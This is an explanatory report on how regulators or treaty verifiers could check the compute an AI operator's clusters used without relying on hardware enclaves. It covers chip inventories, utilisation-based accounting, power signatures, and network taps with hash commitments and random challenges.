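# Verifying AI Compute Use Without Hardware Enclaves on Commodity Clusters and Older Accelerators

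## Compute accounting and why enclaves may not be available

Compute accounting is a way to check what the operator of a large computing site has used it for. The operator, called the "prover" in much of the literature, declares the work the chips did. The verifier, which may be a regulator, a rival state or an international agency, estimates how much work the chips could have done in the same period and checks whether the declared work explains it. Capacity that no verified declaration explains is called the unexplained remainder, and the goal is to show that it is too small to hide a forbidden training run.

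AI accelerators are processors that carry out the same few arithmetic operations on very many numbers at once. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100. Operators connect hundreds or thousands of accelerators into a cluster. The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOPs per second. The same chips can be used for both training and inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over a long series of small updates. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers.

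### A claim that a self-report does not settle

Suppose an operator has to show that 10,000 chips of this kind did not train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. At peak, the cluster performs 10^19 FLOP per second and reaches 10^25 in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Real workloads fall well short of peak, but even at 40 per cent the run takes about a month, so the operator had time for about a dozen such runs in a year. The operator may be telling the truth when it says the chips spent the year answering customers' questions, but a cheating operator would say the same, and the building would look much the same. Shavit (2023) notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that permitted and forbidden training need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

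The claim is also a negative one, and a log file can't show that a training run didn't happen. Shavit proposed proving the negative indirectly, in part by proving which training runs the chips did carry out. Research on verification through compute largely starts from that paper. The design has three parts. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights then in memory. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights, and has to show that the transcript leads to those fingerprints. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up an uncounted stock.

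The firmware needs security features in the chip. Shavit conceded that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in circulation, that many lacked these features, and that those chips limited how small a run the scheme could detect. Many of the approaches to older hardware described below are attempts to replace the firmware.

The amount of compute a verifier can leave unexplained depends heavily on where the rule sets its limit, so a method that is good enough for one threshold may be useless for another. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives a rough example of a declared site with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 FLOP per second. If 1 per cent of that capacity goes to undeclared work, it adds up to 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days, which is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Reaching a limit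 of 10^25 FLOP with the same 1 per cent would take about three years.

### The policy setting

The 10^25 FLOP limit comes from the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses systemic risk and attaches extra duties to it. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary testing agreements. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that all three jurisdictions have relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. Ansari also reviews more ambitious proposals, for a "Global Compute Pause Button" and for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and finds that they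 depend on verification tools that nobody has yet built to the standard a treaty would need.

Diplomacy has advanced a little since September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping asked for closer coordination on AI risks, while Donald Trump said he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*). The next day, Bessent said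 the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

None of these announced steps involves inspecting the other side's computing. The two governments also still disagree about access to chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) records China's objection to a US rule of 16 November that restricts remote access to certain advanced chips. Shavit suggested that the two governments might be able to lift some restrictions of this kind if they could agree on permitted uses of export-controlled chips and had a way to check them.

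### Four things to verify

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the verifier's task into four subgoals:

1. The declared work really took place as the operator described it.
2. The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require, such as an acceptable result on a safety test.
3. Known data centres did no large amount of undeclared work.
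4. Nobody has hidden data centres, or a large scattered stock of chips, that could be used for violations.

If all four hold, no large violation has taken place, where "large" means work that would occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips rather than electricity, which has many other uses, or algorithms and data, which take up too little physical space to track.

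Compute accounting here means checking that declarations are accurate and searching for undeclared work at known sites. These tasks depend on each other, because an operator could declare work that never ran to account for chips that were doing something else. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a study of power metering, therefore has to assume that the declared computation really ran. It acknowledges that a power meter cannot confirm this by itself, and that the confirmation has to come from methods such as re-execution or cryptographic proof.

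Testing whether a declared model is dangerous is a separate science. Hidden sites are a more serious problem because they defeat every method of compute accounting. A verifier cannot meter, sample or re-run anything at a site it does not know about. Baker and colleagues reason that an operator who wants to cheat will violate whichever subgoal offers the lowest chance of detection, so the regime is about as strong as its weakest part, except when several small violations under different subgoals add up to a large one. Perfect accounts for every known data centre are of little use if nobody is tracking chip shipments or looking for unknown buildings.

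Exempting small sites would make an agreement much cheaper to run, but an exemption that is safe when the parties sign may not stay safe for long. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that better algorithms make small amounts of compute steadily more capable, and that distributed training lets an operator combine compute from several sites.

### What an enclave would offer

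A hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a protected area of a chip that isolates a program and signs statements about what ran there. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of each piece of software as it loads. A hash is a short string derived from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and there is no practical way to find another file with the same hash. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a report containing the hashes on request, and a remote verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. Vendors sell this combination of features as confidential computing.

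With enclaves, an agreement could require every chip to run approved software that logs each job, and attestation would show that this software had loaded without exposing any weights or customer data. Baker and colleagues find that security features inside the chip offer the most transparency of any approach they review, because every other approach infers the chip's behaviour from outside and is less precise. They also point to a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Gloria Z argues that because Apple, Google and WhatsApp already design private AI services around enclaves, commercial demand pays for some of the engineering that a verification body would otherwise have to fund. For a domestic regulator dealing with a company that has recent chips and no wish to attack them, an enclave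 may well be the best tool available.

Attestation would still leave a gap in the accounts, because it normally covers one virtual machine (a computer simulated in software, several of which can run on one server), and the rest of the hardware may be busy with something else. Gloria Z's example of the missing 1 per cent concerns this case, a site where every report the auditor sees is genuine. Baker and colleagues sketch a remedy in which the chip can only start with software that logs everything, but they list the protocol for it among the unsolved problems. Even a verifier with good enclaves would need some way to put an upper limit on the computing that attestation doesn't cover.

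### Why a verifier may have to do without

The most obvious obstacle is that older GPUs lack enclaves. NVIDIA introduced its GPU enclave with the Hopper generation, whose main product is the H100, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes it as the only GPU enclave then entering the market on a large scale. Hopper's enclave also requires a host server whose processor has its own enclave. The next generation, Blackwell, closes some of Hopper's gaps.

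| NVIDIA generation | Confidential computing |
|---|---|
| A100 and earlier | None: the feature began with Hopper |
| Hopper (H100) | Encrypts traffic between processor and GPU; leaves the GPU's main memory and the direct links between GPUs unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B100 and later) | Adds encryption of GPU memory and of the direct links between GPUs |

In April 2026 Ansari still named the lack of support for jobs spanning several GPUs as the central limitation of these enclaves, but this is out of date for the newest hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the links within a group of GPUs and lets a remote party check the whole setup. Chips that are already installed do not benefit from this improvement. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone,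 and they put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion.

Published attacks are another reason for caution about enclaves. Designers mainly worried about hostile software, and Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* says the protection is meant to hold "even when attackers have full control over the system's software". An operator under a treaty also has unlimited physical access to the machine in its own building. In October 2025 SecurityWeek reported that researchers with physical access had broken the enclaves on Intel and AMD server processors and could use the result to compromise NVIDIA's as well. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's GPU enclave inherits the security assumptions of the processor enclave beside it. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's enclave technologies during 2024.

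Opinions differ on how much weight to give this record. Gloria Z considers the flaws numerous but fixable, and expects years of adversarial testing to build confidence. Shavit accepted from the outset that an owner with unlimited access can defeat a chip's protections, but argued that most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector would later see. Ansari likewise thinks the right standard is evidence of tampering, comparable to what the IAEA relies on, and that nobody should wait for tamper-proof chips. These positions are reasonable, but they assume that inspectors can get to the chips and that software updates can fix flaws found later, which is often untrue of flaws in hardware.

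Trust in the supplier looks like the hardest problem to solve through engineering. An attestation is only as trustworthy as the keys behind it, and the manufacturer creates those keys. Anyone who holds them, or who can certify new ones, could in principle produce a valid report about software that never ran, without even possessing the chip. A Chinese verifier checking NVIDIA chips in an American data centre would have to trust an American company, and an American verifier checking Huawei chips would have to trust a Chinese one. Gloria Z, who is broadly sympathetic to enclaves, calls this the biggest open question and hopes that open chip designs will eventually resolve it. Until then, a verifier may have to treat even a chip with a flawless enclave as if it had none.

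### An operator that has to stay hidden

Without enclaves, the verifier faces a capable opponent and has little it can rely on. Shavit models the operator as a "covert adversary", cryptography's term for a party that will break the rules only if it can still appear to be keeping them. The operator may be a state, with skilled hackers and engineers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* assumes that the operator controls the workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle states, and that the verifier's only measurement comes from a power meter outside the chips.

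The operator also has reason to distrust the verifier. Model weights, training data and code are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and a verifier with free access to them could copy them. Baker and colleagues note that states have historically insisted on inspection methods that do not leak secrets of this importance. The operator can instead give the verifier hashes of its records, which commit it to their contents without revealing them, and have the originals checked on a neutral cluster, a separate computing site that both sides help to secure.

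The need to stay hidden is the operator's main weakness. An operator that did not mind exposure could turn the inspectors away at the gate, and no technical method would help. A covert one has to cooperate, because refusal would itself count as a sign of guilt, much as it does in a financial audit. It then has to survive every check without knowing where the next one will fall. This is why random sampling works so well. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the chips would reveal a violation if someone examined them, and that the verifier examines *s* of them at random. The chance of missing every one is (1 − *q*)^*s*, so detection with probability *p* requires

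*s* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*).

If *q* is 1 per cent, 230 inspections give a 90 per cent chance of detection. In a large fleet, the number of inspections needed hardly depends on the fleet's size.

In practice a run of a given size takes up a smaller share of a bigger fleet. Shavit accounts for this by setting

*q* = (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*f T*ₘ)).

Here *H* is the size of the run in FLOP, *a* the FLOP that one chip can do in a day, *T* the length of the run in days and *C* the number of chips in the fleet, so the first factor is the share of chips that the run must occupy. The second is the chance that such a chip has saved at least one fingerprint of the weights, given *f* fingerprints a day and *T*ₘ days between inspections. For a run of about 10^25 FLOP, a fleet of 100,000 H100s and a 90 per cent chance of detection within 30 days, Shavit arrives at 771 chip inspections a year.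 For ten million chips the figure rises to 77,200. (Strictly, the guarantee covers runs of at least twice the threshold, since a fingerprint from the permitted first part incriminates nobody.)

Those figures assume chips that record their own fingerprints, which older accelerators do not. The same logic applies if the verifier picks random pieces of declared work and has them checked. The operator has to commit to all its records, by handing over their hashes, before it learns which ones the verifier will pick. Otherwise it could prepare good answers for those and leave the rest false. The records also have to cover all the time the chips were available, because samples from an incomplete list can all pass while the omitted work goes unchecked.

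## Counting a cluster's capacity and its declared work

To find out whether the operator's records are complete, the verifier compares the time they explain with the time the chips had available:

*unexplained remainder* = *available chip-hours* − *chip-hours explained by verified work*

A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, the unit cloud companies normally bill by. Subtracting a cluster's declared work from its capacity is simple, but both numbers take some effort to establish.

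### The inventory and the meter

The audit starts with a list of every AI chip at the site, with each chip's model, serial number and rack position. Ansari considers chip registries feasible in the near term, but on-chip operation counters still lack a working prototype. On existing hardware, the verifier therefore has to work out the total operations from outside the chips.

Some governments already collect part of this information. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), Chinese operators report their computing capacity every quarter, random inspections cover at least a tenth of machine rooms, and provincial authorities check electricity and traffic meters. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that US export records are less useful because they show how many chips a company has received over the years, not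 how many it has at a site today.

Inspectors can check a random sample of serial numbers from the list, sized by the sampling rule given earlier. They also have to check that the chips work. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 US indictment accusing three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of a scheme that used dummy servers to stand in for machines already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that the equipment runs and, where possible, having each chip identify itself cryptographically, which a legacy accelerator may be unable to do. Sampling from the list can't reveal chips that aren't on it, so inspectors also have to go to the racks and check the chips they find there against the list.

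The verifier then needs to know how long the chips were active. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the power distribution units that feed the servers, and protecting the meters with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. The meters can be fairly crude, since detecting whether a chip is busy is much easier than identifying what it is doing. A verifier without meters could count every installed chip as available around the clock, but the operator would also have to explain idle time.

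### From operations to chip-hours

A leading AI company has many kinds of work to declare. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists experiments, evaluations, several stages of training, internal inference (for example, by coding agents) and service to customers. According to the paper, companies will probably track these uses closely because compute is expensive, but sorting them into categories may be difficult.

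To compare the declared work with the available time, the verifier has to know how long a given number of operations takes. This depends on the chip's peak rate, which in turn depends on the number format, meaning the way the chip stores each number and how many bits it uses. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* gives these peaks for the A100:

| Number format | Peak rate (trillion operations per second) |
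|---|---|
| FP32, on the general-purpose cores | 19.5 |
| TF32, a reduced-precision format for matrix units | 156 |
| FP16 or BF16, two 16-bit formats | 312 |
| INT8, 8-bit integers | 624 |

No single figure describes such a chip well. The Chinese statistics convert all capacity to FP32 peaks, which makes regional totals easy to compare. But an A100 then counts as 19.5 teraFLOPS, only a sixteenth of its peak in BF16, a common training format.

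The verifier can estimate the work from the model's design. Training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) for each token (a word or other short piece of text). The forward pass, which computes the model's prediction, takes two of these operations, and the backward pass, which computes how to correct the weights, takes four. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 4.2 trillion tokens therefore needs about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Inference has no backward pass, so it takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

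This rule of thumb leaves out part of the attention mechanism, which relates the tokens in a text to one another. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds the omission negligible for short texts. It matters for long ones, because attention takes as many operations as the network's feed-forward layers once the number of tokens reaches about three times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). An undercount makes the operator's declared work account for too few chip-hours, so the operator has a good reason to supply the more exact calculation. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier confirm the count by analysing the declared model and code or by running parts of the program with a profiler, which records what a program executes.

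Compute rules often also allow estimates based on hardware, which are less helpful here. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the European Commission lets developers estimate training compute from either the model's architecture or the hardware they used. The usual hardware formula multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak rate and utilisation. Avellar and Grunewald propose it for auditing how much compute a cloud company provides to each customer, with a default utilisation where nobody has measured the real one. The formula is reasonable for a customer's bill, but it would be circular in compute accounting because it starts from the same chip-hours that the declaration is supposed to explain.

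### Option A: assume the work ran efficiently

Real programs run well below peak because the chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the number of operations that a workload mathematically requires, as a share of what the chips could have done at peak in the same time. Baker and colleagues set out three options for compute accounting, and the one they call option A assumes a conservatively high MFU:

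*chip-hours explained* = *declared model FLOP* / (*peak FLOP per hour* × *assumed MFU*)

Assuming a higher MFU protects the verifier against an operator that is more efficient than it admits, because the declared work then accounts for fewer chip-hours.

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 A100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares one training run of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in BF16. At 312 trillion operations per second, each chip could do 1.12 × 10^18 in an hour. The share of the month that the run takes up depends on the MFU:

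| MFU | Chip-hours for the run | Share of the cluster's month |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.7 million | 52% |
| 50% | 4.5 million | 62% |
| 35% | 6.4 million | 88% |

If the verifier assumes 50 per cent efficiency, 38 per cent of the month is unexplained. At the same efficiency, the cluster could perform another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. This is more than the strict limit of 10^24 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes, but well below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

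If the operator is honest but its engineers only managed an MFU of 35 per cent, the run took 88 per cent of the month, and more than a quarter of the cluster's time looks unexplained even though the declared run used it. The verifier can't accept the lower figure on the operator's word, because an operator that ran the job at 50 per cent and claimed 35 would look the same on paper and gain 1.9 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

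Option A also fails if the operator achieves a higher MFU than the verifier thought possible. At an MFU of 60 per cent, the run would use 3.7 million chip-hours but the accounts would show 4.5 million, a difference of about a tenth of the cluster's monthly capacity.

One remedy is to estimate utilisation better. Baker and colleagues would base the estimate on the MFU that others have achieved with similar workloads and clusters, or on a theoretical model of the job, though they expect significant error to remain. The verifier would need separate estimates for different kinds of work, since utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent. Training commonly reaches an MFU of around 50 per cent, but an operator serving customers may have to give up some throughput to answer them quickly. The verifier might be able to confirm this reason for lower utilisation by checking, as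 a customer would, that answers arrive quickly.

Another remedy is to help the operator reach the assumed MFU, perhaps with financial compensation. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this would be technology transfer, although an operator already near 50 per cent has limited room to improve. Advice is also unlikely to be enough if the low MFU comes from old chips or a slow network. For such clusters, timing a piece of the declared job on comparable machines may be more practical. The verifier would still have to judge whether the operator's code was slow for a good reason, but it would no longer hold an old cluster to the standard of a modern one.

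### Option B: estimate the operations the chips executed

MFU counts only the operations that a workload requires, but training programs often do some of them twice. During the forward pass, each layer produces intermediate results that the backward pass will need. Storing all of these results takes a lot of memory and reading them back takes time, so many programs discard some and compute them again later, which is called recomputation.

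Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) is the number of operations the chip executed, including these repeats, as a share of its peak. A program that repeats the whole forward pass executes eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, so its HFU is a third higher than its MFU. The inefficient operator in the example, with an MFU of 35 per cent, would then have an HFU of 47 per cent.

In option B, the verifier estimates the total number of executed operations from physical measurements. It then credits the operator with

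*hardware FLOP explained* = *declared model FLOP* × (*HFU* / *MFU*)

and limits how high the ratio may be. A ratio of 1 leaves no room for recomputation. With that limit, an honest operator that repeats the whole forward pass can't explain a quarter of the operations its chips executed. If the verifier allows a ratio of 4/3 instead, an operator that repeats nothing gains room for about 8.3 × 10^23 undeclared operations alongside the run in the example.

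The protocol could require operators to stay within the assumed ratio, but Baker and colleagues warn that banning recomputation altogether would make training substantially less efficient. The loss would probably be greatest on older chips with little memory. Inference has no backward pass, so HFU and MFU are normally equal and option B is easier to apply.

The difficult part is estimating the executed operations. Baker and colleagues suggest recording the chips' power draw and multiplying it by their energy efficiency at each moment:

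*executed operations* = ∫ *P*(*t*) × *e*(*t*) d*t*

Here *P* is the power in watts and *e* is the number of operations per joule. The value of *e* depends on number format, memory traffic, clock speed, temperature and other conditions. Sometimes the verifier may only be able to narrow a chip's activity to a few possible workloads, and the operator would then have to show the results of one of them. Measurements on A100s in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* suggest that power readings alone leave a lot of uncertainty.

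A verifier can't apply the strictest forms of options A and B together to training, because they conflict over recomputation. Option A assumes that the operator achieves the best possible MFU, which may require recomputation, while the strictest version of option B forbids recomputation.

### Option C: match physical signatures

Option C returns to chip-hours but doesn't need an estimate of utilisation. Each workload leaves a pattern over time in a chip's power draw or data traffic, which Baker and colleagues call its physical signature. The verifier works out what signature the declared work should have and counts the hours that match:

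*chip-hours explained* = *active chip-hours with the signature of verified work*

This is much fairer to the inefficient operator, because all the hours its slow training run took should match the expected signature and count as explained. The verifier can learn that signature by running the workload on similar hardware that both sides trust. The operator might also be able to derive it from a model of the workload.

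A hidden flaw in the reference hardware could spoil the comparison. Baker and colleagues also leave open whether an operator could run a job in fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature, which would defeat the method. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports promising early results from measuring GPU current, but these depend on the recordings of declared work being complete.

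Option C is probably most useful as a check on option A. If the operator finds a way to exceed the assumed MFU, the change in its program may produce an unexpected signature.

### Declarations that overstate the work

Re-running samples can confirm that a job produces the recorded result, but the job may have taken less computing than the operator claims. The operator could then use the difference to account for chip-hours used for something else. Baker and colleagues discuss several forms of this problem.

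An operator might declare the same job, or nearly the same job, more times than it ran it. The verifier can search the records for duplicates and require them to be rare. This shouldn't burden an honest operator much, because it would normally save and reuse its answers to repeated requests instead of computing them again.

There may be a way to obtain inference outputs with less compute than running the declared model takes. When the verifier re-runs a sample, it can therefore require both the final answer and the activations, the intermediate values inside the network, to match. Predicting a whole set of activations without running the model should be much harder than predicting a short answer.

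Declared code may also contain operations that contribute nothing to the result, which Baker and colleagues consider the hardest case. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can identify some unused operations, and an AI model trained on code can look for others. Scaling laws, which are empirical formulas relating a model's performance to the compute used to train it, provide a rougher check. A model that performs much worse than expected for its declared compute deserves a closer look, though these formulas may not hold for unusual models.

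The verifier can make the code easier to inspect by requiring a standard structure. For training, Baker and colleagues suggest separate functions for the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, which adjusts the weights by a simple function of the corrections computed in the backward pass. The verifier could isolate these functions from each other and replace the operator's backward pass with one it knows to be correct. It could then concentrate on the forward pass, where the operator has the most freedom.

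Code written this way may run more slowly than the operator's production version. The operator may therefore have to submit both versions, so that the verifier can inspect the first, measure the speed of the second and check that they give similar results. The verifier could also keep the programs in secure storage and examine them again when better tools become available. An operator planning a violation over several years would then have to consider the risk that later tools might expose it.

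### Simulations and other non-AI work

AI chips can also run many jobs that don't involve a trained model, such as physics simulations and drug screening. These jobs may take up much of the time on a shared research cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could move them to other processors, or use a neural network for the same task so that the ordinary checks for AI apply. A laboratory with a lot of existing software is unlikely to want to do either.

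If the work stays on the AI chips, the verifier can often check it much as it would check training. A simulation can save its state at regular intervals, and the verifier can pick two neighbouring saved states and recompute the steps between them. When a program analyses thousands of possible drugs, the verifier can repeat the analysis for a random few. An operator with nothing sensitive to protect can let the verifier see the code and data.

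Baker and colleagues also mention classifying a job as non-AI from its code, its data movements or the architecture of the cluster. This may rule out a training run in that job, but it doesn't show how many chip-hours the job needed. The six-operations rule doesn't apply to such a job, so the best approach is probably to time the recomputed part and scale that time to the whole job.

### Older chips in the accounts

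The peak rate on a data sheet comes from the vendor, and a vendor in the same country as the operator might agree to understate what its chips can do. Baker and colleagues propose checking this figure by comparing the chip with one whose performance the verifier already knows or, for a more precise answer, by removing the chip's layers one at a time and scanning them.

Even an accurate data sheet may overstate what an old chip can do now. Chips slow down when they get too hot, and cooling varies from site to site. Throughput can also vary with the time of day, by 1 to 2 per cent when Meta trained Llama 3, as Baker and colleagues note. In option A, using the full peak for a worn or overheated chip is safe for the verifier but makes the operator look less efficient than it is. Wear affects option B less predictably because it can change how many operations a chip performs per joule.

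Repairs mainly affect the inventory. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which about 0.45 per cent needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, a 10,000-chip cluster would replace about 45 chips a year, though a fleet nearing the end of its life might have more failures. The lost chip-hours hardly matter, but the verifier has to record each new serial number and find out what happened to the old chip, especially if someone could repair it and use it elsewhere.

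Number formats affect both sides of the subtraction. If the operator in the example claimed to have used TF32, which has half the peak rate of BF16, the run would account for 124 per cent of the month at an MFU of 50 per cent. That figure is obviously wrong because it exceeds 100 per cent, but the same false claim about a smaller run could double the time it accounts for without exceeding the total. The verifier therefore needs to confirm the format when it re-runs samples.

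More operations could also fit in the unexplained time if the cluster used a faster number format. In the example, the unexplained 38 per cent of the month is enough for up to 3.1 × 10^24 operations in BF16 at peak speed, or twice as many in INT8. INT8 is much less common for training than for inference, but a verifier that can't rule it out has to use the larger figure.

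## Recording evidence with network taps and hash commitments

The accounts described so far start from records that the operator wrote. If the operator commits to those records before the verifier chooses its samples, it can't rewrite them afterward, but it still decides which records to create.

A network tap is a device on a cable that copies or hashes the traffic passing through, so everything that crosses the cable leaves a hash, whether or not the operator declares it. Cankaya (2026) argues in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* that totals alone, such as the compute used to train a model, reveal too little about whether an operator is following specific rules. The verifier also needs evidence about individual computations.

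### Capture everything, check a random sample

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe how this could work at the outer edge of a data centre:

1. The tap groups the passing traffic into records and hashes each one.
2. The verifier stores the hashes and the times they arrived. The operator stores the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a neutral cluster.
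4. The neutral cluster hashes the data again. If the hashes match, it re-runs the declared computation to see whether the recorded inputs lead to the recorded outputs.

When a record passes the tap, the operator doesn't know whether the verifier will ask for it, so the operator has to be able to justify every record.

The operator also has to keep a record of which data went into which hash. Suppose the tap hashes 150 network packets at a time, each packet carries one token, and two customers receive answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To open it, the operator has to submit both prompts, both answers and a note of where the hashed record ends. Larger groups leave fewer hashes to store but require more recomputation for each challenge. If one hash covered a whole month of traffic, a single challenge would require re-running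 that month's computation.

If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier opens *k* of them at random, then

*chance of detection* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

This is the rule given earlier for inspecting chips, applied to records. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 challenges, which detect misreporting of 0.1 per cent with a probability of 96 per cent. Here too the total number makes little difference, but the share of false records matters a great deal:

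| Share of false records | Chance of detection with 3,200 challenges | Challenges needed for 96% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% | 320 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 3,200 |
| 0.01% | 27% | 32,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% | 3.2 million |

The formula assumes that the neutral cluster detects every false record it opens. If it detects only half of them, the verifier needs about twice as many challenges.

Random sampling is likely to miss a violation that depends on only a few records. Baker and colleagues give the example of a training record made by joining segments of different runs and presented as a single run. Every segment passes when re-run, because only the joins are false. With one false join among 10,000 steps, 100 random checks would have a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues recommend running a test that takes little compute on every segment.

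A stolen or secretly trained model could be just as hard to find by sampling. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs sends out up to 1,260 petabytes a year. A one-terabyte model is less than a millionth of that, so 3,200 random challenges would probably miss it. The verifier would do better to separate out customer traffic and check every large transfer that remains.

Passing the challenges also doesn't show how long the work took. Cankaya and colleagues reason that an operator whose records keep passing would have had no time or spare chips for anything else, but that follows only if the declared work fills the available chip-hours. The verifier therefore still needs the accounts described in the previous section.

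### The Secure Gateway Device

Hashing fixes the content of the traffic, but someone can also hide a message in how the traffic is sent. Cankaya and colleagues designed their Secure Gateway Device to address this. The device must carry all traffic in and out of the cluster and be the accelerators' only connection to the outside world. It sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic, so it receives readable data. A large site would probably use many of these devices, perhaps one for every few thousand chips.

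The device first cleans the packet headers, the labels that tell the network where a packet belongs. The sender can choose some header values freely, and even one free bit per connection could carry about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 requests per second. The device overwrites these values and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right place. It can set unused padding to zero, but some other values must be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess them might hijack the connection.

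A side that supplied the random numbers alone could use them to send messages, so the two sides generate them jointly. Each side's device commits to a number by publishing the number's hash. Both then reveal their numbers, which are combined bitwise. Neither side can control the result because each committed to its number before seeing the other's. The devices prepare these random numbers in advance to avoid delaying packets.

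The gaps between packets can also carry information, so the device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. If it also sends a fixed number of packets for each connection, in a fixed order, the operator can vary little except the times when connections open and close. The delay would be around 10 milliseconds, which a chatbot user is unlikely to notice.

The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes, and that processor could send out the operator's secrets along with the hashes or in place of them. To check for this, the operator puts an optical splitter on the line to the verifier. The splitter is a passive component that diverts part of the light in a fibre into a second fibre, so the operator receives a copy of every bit the verifier gets and can recompute the hashes from its own data. The operator also has a device on that line to even out the timing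 of the hashes, and the verifier uses another splitter to check that this device hasn't altered them.

In this arrangement, the two sides never have to trust the same processor. This is an advantage because nobody can reliably prove to a hostile state that a complex chip contains no hidden functions. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues that found no single method of checking chip design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Splitters are much simpler to inspect, but people still have to confirm that the fibres run where the plans show and that nobody has opened the boxes. Baker and colleagues suggest open designs that are the same for all parties, physical scans, and tamper-evident enclosures that inspectors check at random.

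Hashes could reveal the contents of records that are too short. A language model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could hash every possible one-token message in advance and check which one matches a recorded hash. According to Cankaya and colleagues, one specialised chip could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing many packets together. Guessing becomes impractical with 100 packets per hash.

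### Cost, storage and testing

Cankaya and colleagues assume for their estimates that 100,000 Hopper GPUs only answer customer requests, at 2,000 tokens per second each. Services that stream their answers wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, which makes the traffic far larger than the text.

| Quantity | Upper estimate |
|---|---|
| Outgoing traffic | 40 gigabytes per second |
| Data the operator stores | 1,260 petabytes a year |
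| Hashes the verifier stores, one per token | 200 petabytes a year |
| Hard drives for the operator's data | €22.5 million |

The drives would cost less than 1 per cent of the data centre. Compression and less wasteful formatting could greatly reduce the operator's storage, and hashing 100 packets at a time would reduce the verifier's share to 2 petabytes. The law may be a bigger obstacle than the price, because the operator would have to keep every answer it sent to customers for as long as the verifier might challenge it.

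The processing is also affordable. A mid-range field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, costs about $4,000. It could hash around 410 gigabits per second with 13 per cent of its circuits, which is more than the 320 gigabits per second that the cluster in the example sends out.

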